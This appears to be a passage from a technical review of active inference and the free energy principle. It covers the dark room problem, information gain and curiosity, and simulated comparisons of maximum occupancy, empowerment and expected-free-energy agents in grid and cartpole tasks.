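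Friston, Thornton and Clark also discuss whether the reply is circular. Friston admits to a deliberate tautology, that dark-room agents can exist only where they can survive, and compares it to the one in natural selection. He argues that evolution selects the model with the lowest average free energy for each environment. Clark objects that a wood is home to many species, each adapted in its own way, and that the principle doesn't identify one as the best. The reply shows that avoiding surprise need not lead an animal into the dark, but predicting where it will go instead requires specifying its expectations.

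*The Problems with Prediction* divides the dark room problem into three concerns: whether the theory has any empirical content when applied very broadly, whether it can specify where an organism will settle if not in the dark room, and whether it can account for exploration. A later exchange in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* focused mainly on the first and third.

### The exchange of 2020

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, direct the objection at predictive processing, the theory that the mind's basic aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Saying that people would get hungry and leave does not answer the objection, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, and an agent that cared only about prediction error would have no reason to do anything about it.

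Sun and Firestone then consider the reply that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms. They argue that this is either false, because people don't seem to make such predictions, or trivially true, because one can invent a matching prediction for any behaviour. On this account, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still. They compare the reply to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation would fit anything.

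They also ask why a thirsty person who predicts drinking should go and drink, when giving up the prediction would remove the error just as well. If the prediction cannot be revised, it is hard to see how anyone could fast.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that an agent holds some optimistic predictions with great confidence. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, and the animal forages because it can't easily revise that expectation. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily one. They argue that once researchers specify an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, the theory makes definite predictions about what the organism will do.

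Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describes a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and everything else the body needs. People would still want to leave. If that is because they optimistically predict seeing friends and going on hikes, then "optimistic" just means predicting what one desires, and the theory had promised to do without desires. The rejoinder also describes a person who predicts drinking too much tonight and takes less cash to prevent it. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this prediction should make the person drink more.

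Formal active inference models can explain the drinker's choice because they separate the outcomes an agent predicts from the outcomes it prefers. The drinker predicts that taking plenty of cash will lead to a bad night, prefers a sober one, and so takes less. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, say that these models preserve the traditional division between beliefs and desires, with C as the desires. This accounts for the example but concedes Sun and Firestone's larger point. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain how a firmly held expectation could lead someone to leave the room, but much of the explanation depends on which expectations the person holds. Klein, in another reply, agrees with Sun and Firestone about motivation and argues that a theory of the brain must explain how the brain works as well as match behaviour.

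In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on exploration instead. Leaving the room may increase prediction error now but reduce it later, because the agent learns about the world. They express this through the information gain in G, and point to models that make testable predictions about eye movements and learning. Asked whether this extends to riding rollercoasters and reading poetry, they answer, "In the details, perhaps not."

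Sun and Firestone object that the reply doesn't specify a time horizon, which could be a day or a lifetime. They add that people replay songs they know well, and that a terminally ill person may take a long-awaited trip, although neither activity does much to improve later predictions.

Explaining behaviour by information gain is more informative than explaining it by optimism, because a modeller can calculate how much an action should teach the agent and check whether animals act accordingly. But it combines the idea that information is useful for reaching later goals with the idea that an agent values information for its own sake. Seth and colleagues say the second idea follows naturally from the mathematics, although the paper they cite, by Millidge and colleagues, found that it was built into the definition of G.

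### Looking before choosing

A T-shaped maze shows how much each idea contributes. In Wilson and colleagues' version, the agent has two moves and can go left, right or to a cue. It may observe cheese, a shock, or a signal for left or right.

Suppose one arm gives cheese 90 per cent of the time and a shock otherwise, the other arm does the reverse, and the cue is always correct. An agent that enters an arm has to stay there for its second move. C is 0.64 for cheese, 0.04 for a shock and 0.16 for each signal, the values used earlier for the gambling machine. The agent begins with no idea which arm is better.

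If the agent visits the cue first, that move provides 0.69 of information and scores 1.14, like the machine's central arm. The agent then enters the better arm, where there is nothing left to learn and the expected surprise is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 3.22, or 0.72. The two moves total 1.86.

If the agent goes straight to the left arm, each of its two moves has an expected surprise of 1.83. The two outcomes together provide 0.51 of information about which arm is better, because finding cheese suggests that the agent chose the better arm. Subtracting this information from the summed surprise gives a total of 3.15. The total for the right arm is the same.

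The cue therefore leads by 1.29, of which only 0.18 comes from the extra information itself. The other 1.11 comes from using the signal to choose the better arm. An agent without any information term would also visit the cue, provided it planned how to respond to each signal. Seth and colleagues are right that far-sighted agents have reason to explore, but in this maze most of that reason would remain if the agent cared only about its preferences.

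Now suppose that the better arm is always the left one, and that the agent gradually learns this over many trials.

| Belief that left is better | Information from the cue | Total G, cue first | Total G, left arm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.86 | 3.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.99 | 2.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 1.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.50 | 1.46 |

The agent switches from the cue to the left arm when its belief reaches about 0.78. The rat that Friston and colleagues simulated made the same kind of switch. How soon the agent switches depends on how firmly it held its initial view. If it starts with the equivalent of one past observation for each side, it needs three trials, but if it starts with ten for each side, it needs about 26.

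The agent has one best first move at every belief in the table, except at the switching point, where there is a tie. Its behaviour changes as it learns, but curiosity never gives it a reason to choose at random.

An agent that applied the softmax rule to these totals would vary its choices, but not because of curiosity. With a precision of 1, it would still start with the cue about a quarter of the time when it was certain that left was better and had nothing to learn from the cue.

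### How quickly curiosity fades

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes information about hidden states, such as which arm has the cheese today, from information about the rules, such as how often an arm gives cheese. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* adds a third kind, information about which of several possible models is correct.

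Curiosity about hidden states can last indefinitely. If the experimenter chooses the better arm by tossing a coin before each trial, the agent starts every trial with a belief of 0.5, and the cue is always worth 0.69. The agent will therefore visit the cue every time and then enter the arm it indicates. An observer would see the agent enter each arm about half the time, but that variation would come from the coin.

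As an agent learns about a fixed rule, the information it gains from each new observation shrinks towards zero. Suppose a button lights a lamp with some unknown probability, and the agent starts with the equivalent of one observation of each outcome. The first press gives 0.19 of information about that probability. When the agent has the equivalent of ten observations, evenly split, the next press gives 0.048, and with a hundred it gives 0.005. When the number of observations n is large, the gain is about 1/(2n).

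The value of the next press never reaches zero, but even a small preference eventually outweighs it. If another activity offers nothing to learn but has an expected surprise 0.01 lower, an agent that plans one step ahead will stop pressing the button once it has about 50 observations.

With two identical buttons and no preference between them, the agent may start with either. After one press, that button is worth 0.14 and the other is still worth 0.19, so the agent switches to the second, which it has learned less about. A deterministic rule that depends on the agent's beliefs is enough to make it try both.

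*Active inference and artificial reasoning* argues that there is no fixed mapping from observations to the value of information, because that value changes as the agent learns. It concludes that "one cannot learn to be curious". There is therefore good reason to expect a curious agent to act differently on successive visits to the same place. But if the agent's state includes its beliefs, a fixed mapping from state to the value of information is possible, and the proof of determinism uses that mapping.

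When the agent has learned the rules and can see the state, the information terms are zero and only its preferences guide its choices. If those choices still vary in a stable, familiar task, as they do in some trained animals, information gain cannot explain the variation.

### Worlds that keep curiosity going

Curiosity can last if the world changes while the agent isn't looking. In the two-corner grid of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, looking at a corner is worth 0.50 one step after the last look, 0.63 after two steps and 0.67 after three. An agent that knows the odds of a change keeps having a reason to go back and check, although it could do so on a regular patrol.

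The rules themselves may also drift, which makes old evidence less reliable. If the agent discounts old evidence so that it never has more than the equivalent of about 50 observations, the next observation will always be worth about 0.01. Whether this is enough to keep it exploring depends on how strongly it prefers the alternatives.

Constant, Friston and Clark try to explain how people who seek predictable, familiar environments can also be creative, which they call the "Enlightened Room Problem". They suggest that the answer lies partly in the environment, which people help to build and which keeps giving them new things to predict. This could keep a person learning for life, but how long the variety lasts then depends on the surroundings as well as on the principle, and an agent in a stable world wouldn't benefit.

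A world can also be too large to learn in a lifetime. An agent with a million unopened doors could open a new one every minute for almost two years. If the doors all look alike and are equally easy to reach, the agent expects the same amount of information from each, so their scores tie and it may choose among them at random. A slight difference, such as one door being closer or having a more promising sign, can break the tie.

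Randomness alone doesn't sustain curiosity. Each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair has an entropy of 0.69, but the agent learns nothing about the coin from it. Under G, the agent may still prefer to toss the coin because the outcome varies, as it preferred the coin-flip door, but that preference is separate from curiosity.

### An information term that narrowed behaviour

Adding an information term does not always make an agent's behaviour more varied. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built agents from neural networks and found that adding such a term made one of them repeat a single action.

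Their task uses images of squares, ellipses and hearts. The agent moves a shape up, down, left or right, and has to bring squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent gets a reward that rises towards the correct corner, is zero in the middle and is negative on the wrong side. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 moves, the agent gets a reward of −1.

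One network inferred the hidden state from the image, another predicted the next state for each action, and a third, called the critic, estimated how good each action was. Champion and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 steps and compared a critic based only on reward with one that also included an information term.

The agent with the reward-only critic solved the task, both when it always took the best-scoring action and when it also took some random actions early in training. It kept using left and right to bring shapes to the correct corners. The agent with the information term chose "down" almost every time, and the entropy of its action probabilities soon fell to nearly zero. In another test, all the agents first trained on reward alone for 200,000 steps. Adding even 1 per cent of the information term after that sharply reduced the reward they collected.

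The way the term was calculated explains this. The agent tried to minimise the KL divergence between the state it had predicted and the state it inferred after seeing the next image, which rewarded accurate prediction. The more often the agent moved down, the more data it had about that action and the better it could predict the result, which made moving down look better still. Its predictions for the other three actions remained uncertain. Moving down also had the best average reward of any single repeated action, because the shapes were equally likely to start on either side and the gains and losses cancelled out.

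Standard information gain rewards actions that reduce the agent's uncertainty, but the formula in the experiment penalises them. Suppose an agent thinks two states are equally likely after an action, and the next image makes it 99 per cent sure of one of them. The action's standard information gain is about 0.64 nats. The experiment's formula gives it a penalty of 1.61 nats, and gives no penalty to an action whose result the agent predicted perfectly.

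The reversal came from an approximation. The correct calculation uses each observation that might follow an action and the belief that each would produce. Champion and colleagues replaced all those beliefs with the single belief the agent formed after the image it actually saw. This turned a term that can only lower G into one that can only raise it.

This agent is close to a real case of the dark room. It found something it could predict and kept doing it, although the reward averaged zero. The result shows that a term called information gain can have the opposite effect, but it doesn't count against information gain as the theory defines it. Champion and colleagues note that much of the work on active inference with neural networks builds on the same equation.

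In their 2024 paper on the different forms of G, Champion and colleagues define information gain so that the beliefs before and after an observation both come from the same forecast of the future. They say this prevents the degenerate behaviour in which an agent stops exploring. But correcting the direction of the term may not be enough in practice. One alternative formula tested in the 2023 experiments rewarded the agent when an observation left it more certain than its prediction had been, which is the usual direction. None of the agents using this formula solved the task, and one crashed with a numerical error.

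Drawing actions at random from the softmax rule did not help the agents either, and even the one with the reward-only critic failed. Champion and colleagues suggest that the critic's scores may have been so close together that the agent was choosing almost at random.

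## Maximum occupancy, empowerment and expected free energy compared in simulation

An agent that knows its world has nothing left to learn about it, so curiosity cannot explain why its behaviour keeps varying. The maximum occupancy principle makes variation the goal. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared agents built on this principle with agents that minimise expected free energy and agents that maximise empowerment, and reported that only the maximum occupancy agents ranged widely. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then hid part of the world from the agents and let the free-energy agent choose at random. The results favour maximum occupancy, but several of them depend on how the modellers handled ties, randomness and death.

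### The maximum occupancy principle

Under this principle, a path is worth more the less probable it is. An agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in s′ receives

−α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a).

Its return is the sum of these amounts over all future steps, with the amount t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state. It satisfies

V(s) = αH(A|s) + Σ π(a|s) [βH(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

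If later values are held fixed, the agent maximises an average over its actions plus α times their entropy. This is the same kind of problem as the one that gave the softmax rule, and it has the same kind of solution:

π*(a|s) = exp([βH(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′)]/α) / Z(s).

Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials over all available actions, and V*(s) equals α ln Z(s). A program can find these values by starting with a guess for every state and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure always reaches the same values and that no policy does better than the resulting one.

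A dead agent has one action, which is to stay dead. Both entropies are zero at every future step, so death has a value of zero. Any state with choices ahead has a positive value, so the agent avoids death without a reward for staying alive.

Suppose an agent has nine equally good moves at every step, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99. The value of living is then ln 9/0.01, or about 220. If one move led to certain death, the agent would practically never choose it. If that move instead carried a 1 per cent risk of death, the agent would choose it about a ninth as often as a safe one. With γ at 0.9, the value of living falls to about 22, and the agent chooses the risky move about 82 per cent as often as a safe one.

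Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tried an agent whose only goal was to minimise a penalty for departing from a uniform default policy. The penalty is zero for a living agent that moves at random and for a dead agent with only one action, so this agent had no reason to avoid death. It died very quickly.

The choice of entropy as the measure of occupancy follows from four conditions. The gain from a step must depend only on the step's probability, be larger for less probable steps, and change smoothly with probability. The expected gain from a two-step path must also equal the sum of the expected gains from its steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that −ln p, up to a constant factor, is the only function that meets all four conditions. The logarithm is needed because probabilities multiply along a path while gains must add. For example, steps with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 make a path with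 probability 1/8, and their gains of 0.69 and 1.39 add up to 2.08, which is −ln(1/8).

This theorem concerns the joint probability of an action and its outcome, so it gives the two entropies equal weight and doesn't single out β = 0, the version most of the simulations use. The choice of β matters only in a noisy world. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made movement random in one room of a grid, agents with a larger β spent more time there, although far-sighted agents were less inclined to stay where they couldn't reliably get food.

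### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent could have over its future. For a plan of n steps, it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing action sequences could produce between the sequence and the final state:

E(s) = max I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Sₙ).

In a deterministic world, an agent's n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states it can reach in n steps. For example, an agent in a room of five by five squares might be able to stay put or move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally. From the centre it can reach nine squares in one step, so its one-step empowerment is ln 9, or 2.20. From a corner it can reach four, which gives ln 4, or 1.39.

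An empowered agent compares the states it could move to and goes to the one with the highest empowerment. It doesn't carry out the varied action sequences in the definition of empowerment, so it can seek out a place with many options and then stay there without using them.

The same rule draws agents to points of unstable balance. A slight push makes an upright pole fall left or right, whereas a hanging pole swings back to where it was. The upright pole can reach more distinct futures, so it has higher empowerment. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz found this preference for unstable points in their 2023 comparison, which also used a grid and a pole on a cart.

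Unlike path entropy, empowerment can't be computed from the values of later states, because the mutual information of a path isn't the sum of the mutual information of its steps. The program has to evaluate each state separately, considering up to 59,049 action sequences per state with nine actions and five steps.

### Four rooms with food

The grid in the 2024 comparison has four rooms of five by five squares, joined by small openings, which makes 104 locations. Each room has food in one corner. The agent's energy runs from 0 to 100 and falls by one unit per step, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. It has up to nine actions, fewer next to walls because it can't choose to walk into them.

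| Agent | How it chose | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | At random, using the formula for π* | Visited all four rooms |
| Empowerment, five steps ahead | Moved to the most empowered state | Alternated between the middle of a room and its food |
| Expected free energy, 200 steps ahead | Took the action with the lowest G | Went to the food and stayed |
| Reward for survival, with a tiny bonus for food | Took the best action, but a random one 45 per cent of the time | Lingered near one food source |
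| Random walker | Uniformly at random | Died before seeing much of the grid |

The researchers mapped where each agent went. They also measured the share of locations that the maximum occupancy and reward agents each visited in episodes of 50,000 steps. The maximum occupancy agent visited every location unless food restored very little energy.

The maximum occupancy agent became predictable when it had only five units of energy left, heading for food with little or no variation. In another simulation, where it played a mouse pursued by a cat, it ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked being caught when it was close to starving. Its formula gives every available action some probability, but nearly all the probability goes to one action when a mistake would soon be fatal. Deterministic action in some situations is therefore not an objection to a theory, since the critics' preferred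 alternative produces it too.

The free-energy agent stayed at the food because C was slightly higher there than elsewhere. If C were 1 per cent higher, for example, each step at the food would score about 0.01 lower than a step elsewhere, which adds up to about 2 over a 200-step plan. Movement in the grid is deterministic, so nothing offsets this advantage, and the agent goes to the nearest food and stays there.

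But this also requires the agent to minimise G exactly. Stepping off the food for one move and then returning raises G by only 0.01, so under the softmax rule with a precision of 1, the agent would be about 99 per cent as likely to do that as to stay.

The comparison therefore changed both the agent's goal and its rule for choosing actions. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how to separate the two. It divided active inference into an inference method, an objective and an action-selection method, and showed that empowerment or another motivation could replace expected free energy while the rest stayed the same. In the standard form that the paper reconstructed, the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the reward agent act randomly often enough to match the maximum occupancy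 agent's lifespan, but didn't do the same for the free-energy agent.

### Ties in the grid and on the cart

If C is exactly the same for every living state, the free-energy agent scores all moves equally as long as they leave it a way to survive the next 200 steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute the variability that remained in the grid with a uniform C to these ties, which implies that the simulated agent chose among the tied moves at random. Such an agent should wander freely until it has just enough energy to reach food, and then go straight there. A maximum occupancy agent should turn back sooner, because a low reserve limits its later choices, but the general pattern is similar.

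The second environment was the cartpole, a standard control problem. A cart with a pole hinged on top moves along a short track, and the agent can push the cart gently or hard in either direction or do nothing. The agent fails if the cart reaches either end of the track or the pole tilts more than 36 degrees. Many versions of the task stop at 12 degrees, so this one leaves more room to move.

The maximum occupancy agent used most of the track and swung the pole from side to side, which the researchers liken to dancing. The empowered agent stayed close to upright and made small corrections. The free-energy agent also avoided large angles. It visited states with lower entropy than the maximum occupancy agent did at every planning horizon tested, and with a longer horizon it came to resemble an agent rewarded only for survival.

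A preference for particular states can't explain this result, because C was uniform over all the states in which the agent hadn't failed. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say the reward agent kept the pole upright because this is the safest position. But the cart moves deterministically, and if the agent can predict the motion perfectly, every state from which it can still recover is equally safe. An agent that breaks ties at random should then let the pole swing until it is almost too late to save it.

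The numerical method is a likely explanation. The researchers computed values for the cartpole on a grid with 31 points for each of its four continuous variables, and interpolated between them. Near the boundary between states the agent can recover from and states it can't, interpolation mixes the values of the two. This has the same effect as adding a little noise to the cart's motion, and it gives the upright position a slight advantage that breaks the ties. If they computed G on the same grid, part of the free-energy agent's caution came from the approximation rather than the theory. An exact calculation or a finer grid would show how much.

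Ties leave the free-energy agent's variability open, whereas the maximum occupancy principle determines how varied an agent should be.

### Whether path entropy is a fair test

A maximum occupancy agent is bound to do well on path entropy, because that is what it maximises. A free-energy agent has a different objective, so the measure puts it at a disadvantage. The comparison is still informative if the aim is to explain why animals vary their behaviour, because a theory that produces too little variation fails to explain this. But the comparison doesn't show that the variation is useful, or that the amount is right.

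Measures that neither agent maximises provide better evidence, and several come from comparisons with the reward agent. In the cat-and-mouse grid, the mouse could lure the cat away from the food by circling an obstacle. The maximum occupancy mouse circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas 90 per cent of the reward agent's circuits were clockwise. In a simulation of a four-legged robot with limited energy, the maximum occupancy agent reached food sooner and by more varied routes than the reward agent.

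In both tests, the researchers matched the two agents' average lifespans by adding random actions to the reward agent. These were just as frequent in danger as in safety, while the maximum occupancy agent varied its actions when it was safe to do so. The maximum occupancy agent therefore has an advantage, because it gets more variety for the same risk. The added random actions may also have made the reward agent look clumsier than necessary, since they would slow its trips to the food.

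These results don't transfer directly to free-energy agents. Minimising G amounts to maximising survival only in a deterministic world, and the cat moves partly at random. A free-energy agent in this simulation would also gain from situations where the cat's next move was hard to predict.

### Two food sources that the agent can't see

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote removed two of these weaknesses. In their five-by-five grid, an agent's sensory readings about whether either corner has food are coin flips unless it is standing on that corner, so the ambiguity term in G can affect its choices. They also varied the precision of the free-energy agent's choices, from nearly random to nearly deterministic. The agents store up to 30 units of energy, and a meal restores 15.

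They first made the free-energy agent's choices nearly deterministic. It went to one food source and stayed nearby, while the maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between the two. The empowered agent also stayed near one source. It planned five steps ahead, and the other source was eight moves away. Planning ten steps ahead would have meant evaluating almost ten million action sequences for each state instead of 3,125.

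The free-energy agent had no built-in preference for the corners, because its C was uniform over locations. Its reasons for staying can be worked out from the other parts of G. Consider the simplest version of the grid, in which food comes and goes regardless of where the agent is:

- On an ordinary square, the readings about both corners are coin flips, so the ambiguity is 2 × 0.69 = 1.39. On a corner, one of the readings is exact and the ambiguity is only 0.69.
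- On an ordinary square, the agent knows what its energy will be. If it stays on a corner, it doesn't know whether it will eat, so its next state has an entropy of 0.50, which lowers the risk by that amount.

Each step on a corner therefore scores 1.19 lower than a step elsewhere, even without counting starvation. A walk to the other corner includes seven steps on ordinary squares, which together raise the score by about 8. In this grid the two terms keep the agent in place, because only the food squares have both clear observations and uncertain outcomes. Researchers usually credit the same terms with making active inference agents explore and keep their options open.

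*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* had objected that the ambiguity term had no effect in the earlier experiments. Here the term did have an effect, and the agent's range became narrower. But the result depends on where information is available. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote themselves expect an active inference agent to explore widely in a world with many hidden things to check.

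### Turning precision up and down

The free-energy agent explores more but dies sooner when it chooses its actions at random. At a precision of 0.5, it lived for an average of 539 steps, and the entropy of the squares it visited was 2.7 out of a possible 3.2. At a precision of 10, it lived for 4,883 steps, but the entropy fell to 0.7 and it spent 99.8 per cent of its time on a single food source.

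The change between these extremes was fairly sudden. With a precision of 1 or less, the agent reached both sources in at least 80 per cent of episodes. At 1.6 it reached both in half of them, and at 2.5 in only 5 per cent. Its actions at 2.5 were still quite random, with an entropy 60 per cent of the maximum when it had 22 units of energy. The agent kept varying its moves but almost always drifted back to the same corner, so measuring action entropy alone would have missed the narrowing of its range.

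The most informative comparison is at a precision of 0.8, where the free-energy agent and the maximum occupancy agent had about the same action entropy and similar lifespans.

| | Maximum occupancy | Expected free energy, precision 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

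The free-energy agent made fewer trips than the maximum occupancy agent at every precision Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried, so the difference between the two isn't only in how randomly they choose. Much of it comes from the extra penalty of 1.19 that the free-energy agent receives for each step away from food. The maximum occupancy agent has no such penalty and, when well fed, is nearly indifferent about where it goes.

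The experiment doesn't test every stochastic version of active inference, because this agent's recursive G includes no bonus for being able to vary its actions later. An agent with that bonus at every future step would be closer to the theory Kiefer defends and is the obvious next one to compare.

In this grid, the free-energy agent's lifespan rises steadily with precision, so a maximum occupancy agent that lives about as long as a free-energy agent with a precision of 0.8 dies much sooner than a nearly deterministic one. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that maximum occupancy achieves exploration and survival together. This is true in that the maximum occupancy agent explores more than a free-energy agent with a similar lifespan, but an animal that needed to live as long as possible would do better near one food source.

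They add that the maximum occupancy agent has no parameter like precision to tune. With β at zero, changing α does leave the policy the same, but the discount factor γ affects how random the agent is. In the earlier example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 took the agent from mostly avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death to almost ignoring it. Both agents in the grid had γ = 0.99, and a different value would have changed the comparison.

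### The price of dying

The free-energy agent also needs a value of G for death, and this value affects how varied its behaviour is. If living states have a weight of 1 in the preferred distribution and death has a weight of 10⁻⁶, each step spent dead adds −ln 10⁻⁶, or 13.8, to G before discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an endless series of such steps adds up to 13.8/0.01, or about 1,382.

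Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried three values:

- At zero, dying cost nothing. For precisions up to about 2.5, the agent rated being nearly dead above being fully fed, and its behaviour was both random and self-destructive.
- At 1,382, the agent lived much longer but used a much smaller part of the grid. Once its energy fell below about 10 to 15, its choices were almost deterministic at every precision.
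- At 100, it avoided death but still behaved randomly enough to explore.

The main experiments used 100 because it let the agent both survive and explore. By the paper's own formula, this implies a weight of 0.37 for death, so the agent treats being dead as about a third as desirable as being alive. The risk term in the same model uses a weight of one in a million.

This inconsistency matters for the comparison at moderate precision. It made the free-energy agent's behaviour more varied than its stated preferences warrant, so correcting it would strengthen the criticism that such agents behave too uniformly. Correcting it would also lengthen the agent's life and change the precision at which its lifespan matched the maximum occupancy agent's. The numbers in the table therefore hold for only one penalty for death. The result for the nearly deterministic agent is more secure, since its behaviour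 was almost the same at all three penalties.

### Kiefer's reply

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that all three theories describe agents that maximise entropy subject to constraints. An empowered agent maximises the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes, which is the entropy of the actions minus the entropy that remains once the outcome is known. It therefore keeps its possible actions varied, under the constraint that their results are distinguishable. An active inference agent minimises G, which at each step is an expected cost minus the entropy of the predicted states, so it keeps its future states varied under the constraint that they fit its model of itself.

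Kiefer argues that the maximum occupancy principle, though it seems to have no constraint, has one in its assumption that death has zero entropy. When a real animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, so the entropy of the whole system goes up. A theory that simply favoured entropy should then make death attractive. Maximum occupancy agents avoid death only because the modeller has already divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states, and has decided that a dead agent has no actions.

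A defender of maximum occupancy can answer that the principle concerns the variety of what the agent does and what follows, not the entropy of the whole system, and that a corpse does nothing. This answer works when β is zero, but Kiefer's objection has force when β is positive. Suppose that α and β are both 1, and that the model includes the decay of the body as random jumps between ten equally likely states. Being dead is then worth ln 10/0.01, or about 230. Being alive with nine moves in a deterministic world is worth only 220, so the agent would choose to die. To prevent this, the modeller has to leave decay out of the model.

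The constraint can also be made exact for β = 0. If every living state offers n actions, then

H(A|s) = ln n − KL(π‖uniform).

A maximum occupancy agent in such a world behaves exactly like one that receives a reward of ln n for each step it is alive and is penalised for departing from random movement. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge a version of this equivalence, but object that it requires a default policy containing actions a dead agent can't take. In the grid of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, a living agent has five actions everywhere, because walking into a wall counts as an action even though the agent stays where it is. Its implicit reward for staying alive is therefore ln 5, or about 1.61, per step.

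This reward depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If each of the five moves came in two versions with identical effects, the reward would rise to ln 10, or 2.30. The agent would become more careful to stay alive, although it could do nothing new. A free-energy modeller has to decide how strongly the agent prefers life to death, and a maximum occupancy modeller makes a similar decision by choosing what counts as a separate action.

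Almost any goal can be written as entropy plus a constraint, so the theories can share Kiefer's common description and still differ in practice. With similar action entropy and lifespans, the maximum occupancy agent crossed the grid more than three times as often as the free-energy agent. Kiefer also accepts that committing to a specific goal means giving up some options, so an active inference agent with strong preferences should behave differently from an agent that only seeks empowerment.

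## Whether the claim reaches the principle itself

A modeller chose the preferred distribution, C, of every simulated free-energy agent in advance. When the free energy principle is treated as physics, C is instead the long-run distribution of the system's own states. A restless animal then has a broad C, and the principle does not force it to repeat itself. Whether the collapse claim applies to this version depends on how such a system moves and on where noise enters the derivation of G.

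### A boundary and a steady state

The physics starts from a set of states x that change according to fixed rules plus random disturbances:

dx/dt = f(x) + noise.

The states fall into four groups, which *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a single cell. The internal states are the chemistry inside the cell, the external states are its surroundings, the sensory states are its surface, and the active states are the protein filaments beneath the surface. The surroundings affect the inside only through the surface, and the inside affects the surroundings only through the filaments. Together, the sensory and active states form the Markov blanket.

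Suppose that the system has reached a steady state, so the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes. Suppose also that inside and outside are statistically independent once the state of the blanket is known. Each blanket state then goes with a most likely internal state and a distribution over external states. For example, sugar outside a cell might bind to its surface and raise the level of an enzyme inside. An observer could work out the likely amount of sugar from the enzyme level, as if the cell had estimated it. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the central idea is that a system can keep its steady state against disturbances only if its inside in some sense models its outside. The free energy here is a statistical quantity and, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out, not a physical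 free energy.

### Motion at steady state

A system can keep moving while its distribution stays steady. Friston and Ao split the flow f into two parts. One part moves the system towards more probable states and so counters the spread caused by noise. The other circulates along lines of equal probability, like a walker following a contour around a hill. This circulation changes neither the surprise nor the long-run distribution.

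Their simplest example is a moving mass with a position x and a velocity v. If the mass is on a spring, its motion is

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −x − γv + noise.

The term −x is the pull of the spring, and γ sets the friction and the strength of the random kicks, whose variance is 2γ per unit of time. For any positive γ, the long-run distribution is a bell curve with a variance of 1 in both position and velocity. The surprise of a state is (x² + v²)/2 + ln 2π, so equally probable states lie on circles around the point of rest.

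Without friction or kicks, the mass would swing forever on one circle and its surprise would never change. Friction lowers the surprise at an average rate of γ and the kicks raise it at the same rate, so average surprise stays at 2.84 and the mass never settles in its most probable state, motionless at the centre.

An undisturbed swing takes 2π units of time. The regularity of the motion depends on γ:

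| γ | Entropy of visited states | Correlation between position now and one swing later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 2.84 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 0.01 |

The mass swings almost periodically with the smallest γ, but with the largest, its current position is almost useless for predicting its position one swing later. C is the same in all three cases, so a broad C allows irregular behaviour without requiring it.

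Friston and Ao also make a stronger claim, that action minimises the entropy of the states an agent visits. An agent with full control over its states could do this by choosing one state and staying there. Friston and Ao point out that a small set of states can still have a complicated shape, and compare this to driving a car within a small margin of error. This is a good reason not to equate low entropy with simple behaviour. But a driver who kept to a shorter road would have even lower entropy, so something other than minimising entropy has to determine how far the agent travels.

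### Wandering without random actions

In the same paper, Friston and Ao criticised optimal control on grounds that closely resemble the collapse claim. Optimal control uses a cost function to assign each state a value, and the agent moves towards states of higher value. They argued that, without circulating flow, such a policy can only lead to a fixed point and so describes "agents who would optimally do nothing".

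They illustrated their alternative with a car in a valley. The car has to park partway up a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent expects friction to be negative wherever the car shouldn't park, so that the car speeds up, and very high at the parking place. The real friction is constant, but the agent acts to make its expectation come true. It does this without learning a value for each position. The car explores the slopes until it reaches the parking place, and stays there.

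To make the car wander, Friston and Ao added a state of satiety, which rises while the car is parked and decays afterwards. When satiety is high, every place is acceptable, so the car rolls down to the valley floor and rests. Once satiety has decayed, the car climbs back to the parking place, and the cycle repeats.

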